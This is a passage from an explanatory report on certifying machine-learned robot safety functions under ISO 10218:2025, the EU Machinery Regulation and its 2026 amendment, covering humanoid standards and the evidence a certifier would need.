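Worst-case separation has the best chance of being certified because every part of it has a fixed function that engineers can test. SARA shield's check is also a fixed program, so engineers could develop it to meet the standard's software rules. But it would need a certified way to measure the person's whole body, and the research versions used motion capture or ordinary cameras.

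Contact limits are almost as easy to certify as long as the tool stays the same, but certification is harder when the permitted speed depends on a vision model that identifies the object in the gripper.

Of the learned parts, the forecaster has come closest to certification, with an estimated PFH_D just under the PL d limit. But that estimate covers only one of the requirements, and the system has a single channel. A forecast can still help today if it is used only to choose the robot's path, as in Basei and colleagues' experiment, while a certified monitor limits the speed.

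Nobody has shown how to derive a failure rate for safety training or uncertainty alarms from the network. Developers can still use both methods to prevent accidents, but the integrator can't rely on them in the safety calculation.

A common design leaves the policy uncertified and pairs it with a certified monitor, which has its own sensors and can stop the motors whatever the policy commands. Developers can then retrain the policy every week without recertifying the monitor, as long as the new policy cannot change the monitor's settings and the risk assessment still holds.

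The risk assessment is the weak point. A monitor certified to stop the arm before it reaches a worker does not protect the worker from solvent leaking from a bottle the arm has picked up. The integrator has to foresee such hazards, and the list is very long when the policy accepts any spoken instruction.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed, and whom it leaves out

The 2011 edition generally required PL d for a robot's safety functions. The new edition, as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms limited to a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 0.25 metres per second, and requires only PL b. All other robots are Class II and require PL d. The 50-newton limit is below the 65 newtons that the contact limits allow on a face, which helps explain the lower grade. PL b permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d,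 but hardly any robot that runs a VLA policy is small enough for Class I. Annex C of Part 2 sets minimum levels for particular safety functions in the finished installation.

For separation monitoring, the new edition adds a safety function to Part 1, alongside the binding distance formulas in Annex L of Part 2. This function limits the robot's stopping time or stopping distance. Manufacturers of robots without it must measure stops at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, load and reach. A program that repeats one path needs few of these values, but a VLA policy may extend the arm with a heavy load at any moment. With the function, the integrator can enter one guaranteed stopping time in the formula without predicting what the policy will do.

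Annex M lists force and pressure limits for contact with 29 body regions, and Annex N describes how to measure an impact with a calibrated device. ISO marks both annexes as informative, so they are guidance, but the main text requires integrators to measure forces and pressures and to assess contact with the head and face separately. Hartmann and colleagues point out that integrators choose the measuring points by experience, and suggest that simulation could find the worst ones. A programmed arm may have a dozen candidate points, but for a policy that can approach the tray from any side, holding any bracket, simulation may be the only practical way to search.

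The new edition also changes what the integrator has to assess, because ISO now defines a robot application to include the workpieces and the task program as well as the machine. For a foundation model, the nearest thing to a task program is the policy together with every instruction someone might give it. To keep the assessment finite, the integrator has to restrict the instructions, the objects and the space in which the arm may move.

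The standard assumes a workplace where everyone near the robot is a working adult, so it does not cover many of the people developers hope to serve. Besides household products and public service robots, it excludes medical use, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and any place open to the public or to "non-working adults". The robot that fed a person with a fork in the PACS trials and a kitchen robot near a child would probably both fall outside it. The standard also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots.

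### Sensors that detect people, and standards for AI

Certified laser scanners monitor only a flat plane. Protective devices that use stereo vision, in which two or more cameras measure depth, can monitor a volume around the robot. The technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 sets requirements for how these devices detect objects in a defined zone, including under difficult lighting.

Certification covers a narrower task than the research systems perform. A protective device has to react to any object above a certain size, whether it is a forearm or a cardboard tube. A laboratory can test this by moving a test object through the zone. SARA shield, however, needs to locate each forearm, hand and head, and a forecaster needs their movements over two seconds. A test object can't show how well a network finds the elbow of someone in a loose jacket.

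The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods can assure it. One role category covers AI that makes decisions within the safety function, as a forecaster would if it set the speed limit. Another covers AI that has no safety function but can still affect safety, such as a VLA policy behind a certified monitor. The report also distinguishes between AI that engineers can develop under existing functional-safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It gives guidance but no pass criteria. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to add requirements.

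### The European Machinery Regulation

European machinery law is mandatory, unlike standards, which are voluntary in principle. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 10218 because it protects consumers as well as workers. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical rules, so whether it applies to a home robot will depend on how the robot is classified.

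Every control system must meet the requirement that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Policies such as π0.5 make errors in a substantial share of their runs, so a manufacturer can hardly meet this requirement with the policy alone. The obvious solution is to add a monitor that keeps those errors from hurting anyone.

For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", the Regulation adds three requirements:

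- The control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Software that ensures a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

A certified position limit can enforce the movement space. The defined task is harder, because no such limit distinguishes packing brackets from throwing them.

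The strictest rule concerns learning within the safety function. Annex I lists six product categories that require assessment by an independent body. One, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is any safety component that performs its safety function through machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another is machines with such systems built in. A learned forecaster that sets the robot's speed limit could fall into either category, depending on whether a company sells it separately or builds it into a machine. A VLA policy that only packs brackets falls into neither because it performs no safety function.

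It is unclear whether the rule covers a network whose weights no longer change, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers behaviour learned in training as well as learning that continues in use. Parts of the Regulation suggest otherwise. For instance, the risk assessment must include hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" during its life, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. Intertek's reading fits the rule's purpose better. An independent check is useful because nobody can derive a network's behaviour from its weights, and that is still true when the weights are frozen. A manufacturer who assumes the rule excludes frozen networks risks having to repeat the assessment.

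Under the Regulation, a category of machinery can also become exempt from compulsory assessment. A category with a serious potential risk belongs on the strict list if harmonised standards are missing or "there is a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". The European Commission can move it to a less strict list once none of the grounds for the strict list apply.

Retraining a robot's policy may count as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation. This is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, for example new protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system. If a factory fine-tunes a policy and the existing monitor still covers every hazard, the change probably doesn't qualify. A change may qualify if the robot now handles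 blades and the cell needs another safeguard. This gives manufacturers a further reason to keep the monitor separate and to plan for retraining from the start.

### The amendment of July 2026

Until this summer, learned safety components in machinery also faced the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted on 8 July 2026, removes machinery from the direct scope of those rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

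*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, lists autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people among the products affected. In principle, their manufacturers no longer need two separate assessments. The Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, and its existing safety requirements are unchanged.

Trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) write for the European Trade Union Confederation that the change followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards in the meantime. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

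The amendment creates less of a gap than this suggests, because it also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have had to wait until then anyway. However, it is still uncertain what the new requirements will contain, and the concern about records is valid. The Machinery Regulation requires safety data to be kept only so that the manufacturer can prove conformity when a national authority asks. It does not give the forklift driver or a safety representative the right to see the data.

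Until the new requirements have their own standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard has appeared, on quality management. A quality system can require a company to test its forecaster, but it doesn't set a limit on how many hands the forecaster may miss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to limit their liability by considering the state of science and technology.

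### Robots that have to balance

Humanoids have even fewer standards to rely on. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide in Robot Magazine that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None had been published by September 2026. The most relevant to a factory, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that balance through active control, and it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482 was in its final approval stage.

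A manufacturer can still sell a walking robot in Europe by showing directly that it meets the law's safety requirements. But without a standard, the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on basic matters, such as how far a robot may travel before it counts as stopped, or whether a controlled fall is ever acceptable. The usual division between an uncertified policy and a certified monitor also doesn't fully work for a humanoid. The monitor can trigger a stop, but the robot relies on its balancing policy to stop without falling over, and its stopping time depends on that policy.

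China's industry ministry published a draft guideline in August that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover areas including testing, capability grades, safety governance and ethics. The comment period ended on September 23. China also aims to have the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, so many robots may be at work before the standards exist. The guideline is a plan for writing standards, and the number planned does not indicate how strict they will be.

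Research has done little to fill the gap. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

### Fixed functions or better ones

Many safety engineers want functions that are fixed and testable, mainly because they can list the ways a fixed function fails. A dirty scanner window, a worn brake and a cut cable each have a known effect and a known test. A learned model may fail on a combination of clothing, light and posture that nobody thought of, and a software update may fix that case while breaking another.

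Developers reply that the rules compare a learned system with perfection, when they should compare it with what factories use now. A camera system that misses one hand in 10,000 could still prevent injuries if the alternative is a floor scanner that can't detect hands at all. Overcautious limits can also be dangerous, because workers have a motive to defeat a safeguard that stops the arm every time someone reaches across the bench. ISO 10218-2 now includes guidance on preventing this at loading stations. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique, which notes that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome.

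The rules are less restrictive than this argument implies, because a factory may make a robot safer by adding an uncertified learned hand detector that stops the arm earlier than the scanner would. But the factory may not use the detector to justify shortening the distance at which the scanner stops the arm. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed and floor space, which matter to a business but don't by themselves prevent injuries. Trials of learned systems so far have measured completed tasks, collisions and forecast errors, and are far too small to show a change in injury rates.

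The developers' case is strongest for hazards that no fixed function can detect, such as the handle of a hot pan sticking out over a stove, for which nobody sells a certified sensor. If certification were the only measure of safety, a robot that prevents nine in ten of these accidents would count as no safer than one that has no protection against them. Where the state of the art can't meet a safety objective, the Machinery Regulation still requires the manufacturer to approach it "as far as possible". A trained policy could help meet that requirement, as long as nobody uses it to justify removing a safeguard that works.

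Demonstrations won't settle which of these methods can be certified. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, and notes that a polished demo shows nothing about the rare, messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe.

### Evidence that would move a certifier

A certifier would first need one fixed version of the network, a stated list of the tasks, lighting conditions and clothing it is meant to handle, and a program that detects when the robot leaves those conditions. Every retrained version would have to pass the same tests again, on data its developers had never used.

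The next requirement is evidence about failures that share a common cause. Suppose a learned camera system and a scanner each miss one approaching person in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. If 2 percent of the camera's misses coincide with a scanner miss, both miss the same person once in 50,000 approaches. Engineers can tell these cases apart by collecting 1,000 camera misses and checking what the scanner did each time. They should find about one shared miss if the misses are unrelated and about 20 if 2 percent coincide. Collecting that many misses takes roughly a million approaches, or 100 hours for 1,000 robots that each record ten approaches an hour. The engineers would also need a third record, such as video that people review, because neither system registers a person whom both have missed.

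Engineers could establish diagnostic coverage by introducing faults deliberately. They would freeze the image, delay it, cover half a lens or shift a camera by two degrees, and check that the robot stops within its stated reaction time. If the system detects all of 29 faults drawn at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its coverage is above 90 percent. This test is one of the cheapest on the list and needs no people near the robot.

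Developers could also lower the performance level they have to reach. If a certified limit keeps the robot slow enough that a wrong forecast can cause a bruise but no lasting injury, the chart in ISO 13849-1 requires at most PL c, which permits three times as many dangerous failures as PL d. The forecaster would then let the robot work at speeds where contact could cause pain but not serious harm. However, Annex C of ISO 10218-2 may still require PL d for the function. The available data also show where pain begins and where the skin of a pig's foot breaks, but not where lasting injury to a human hand begins, so a certifier would have good reason to ask for a wide margin.
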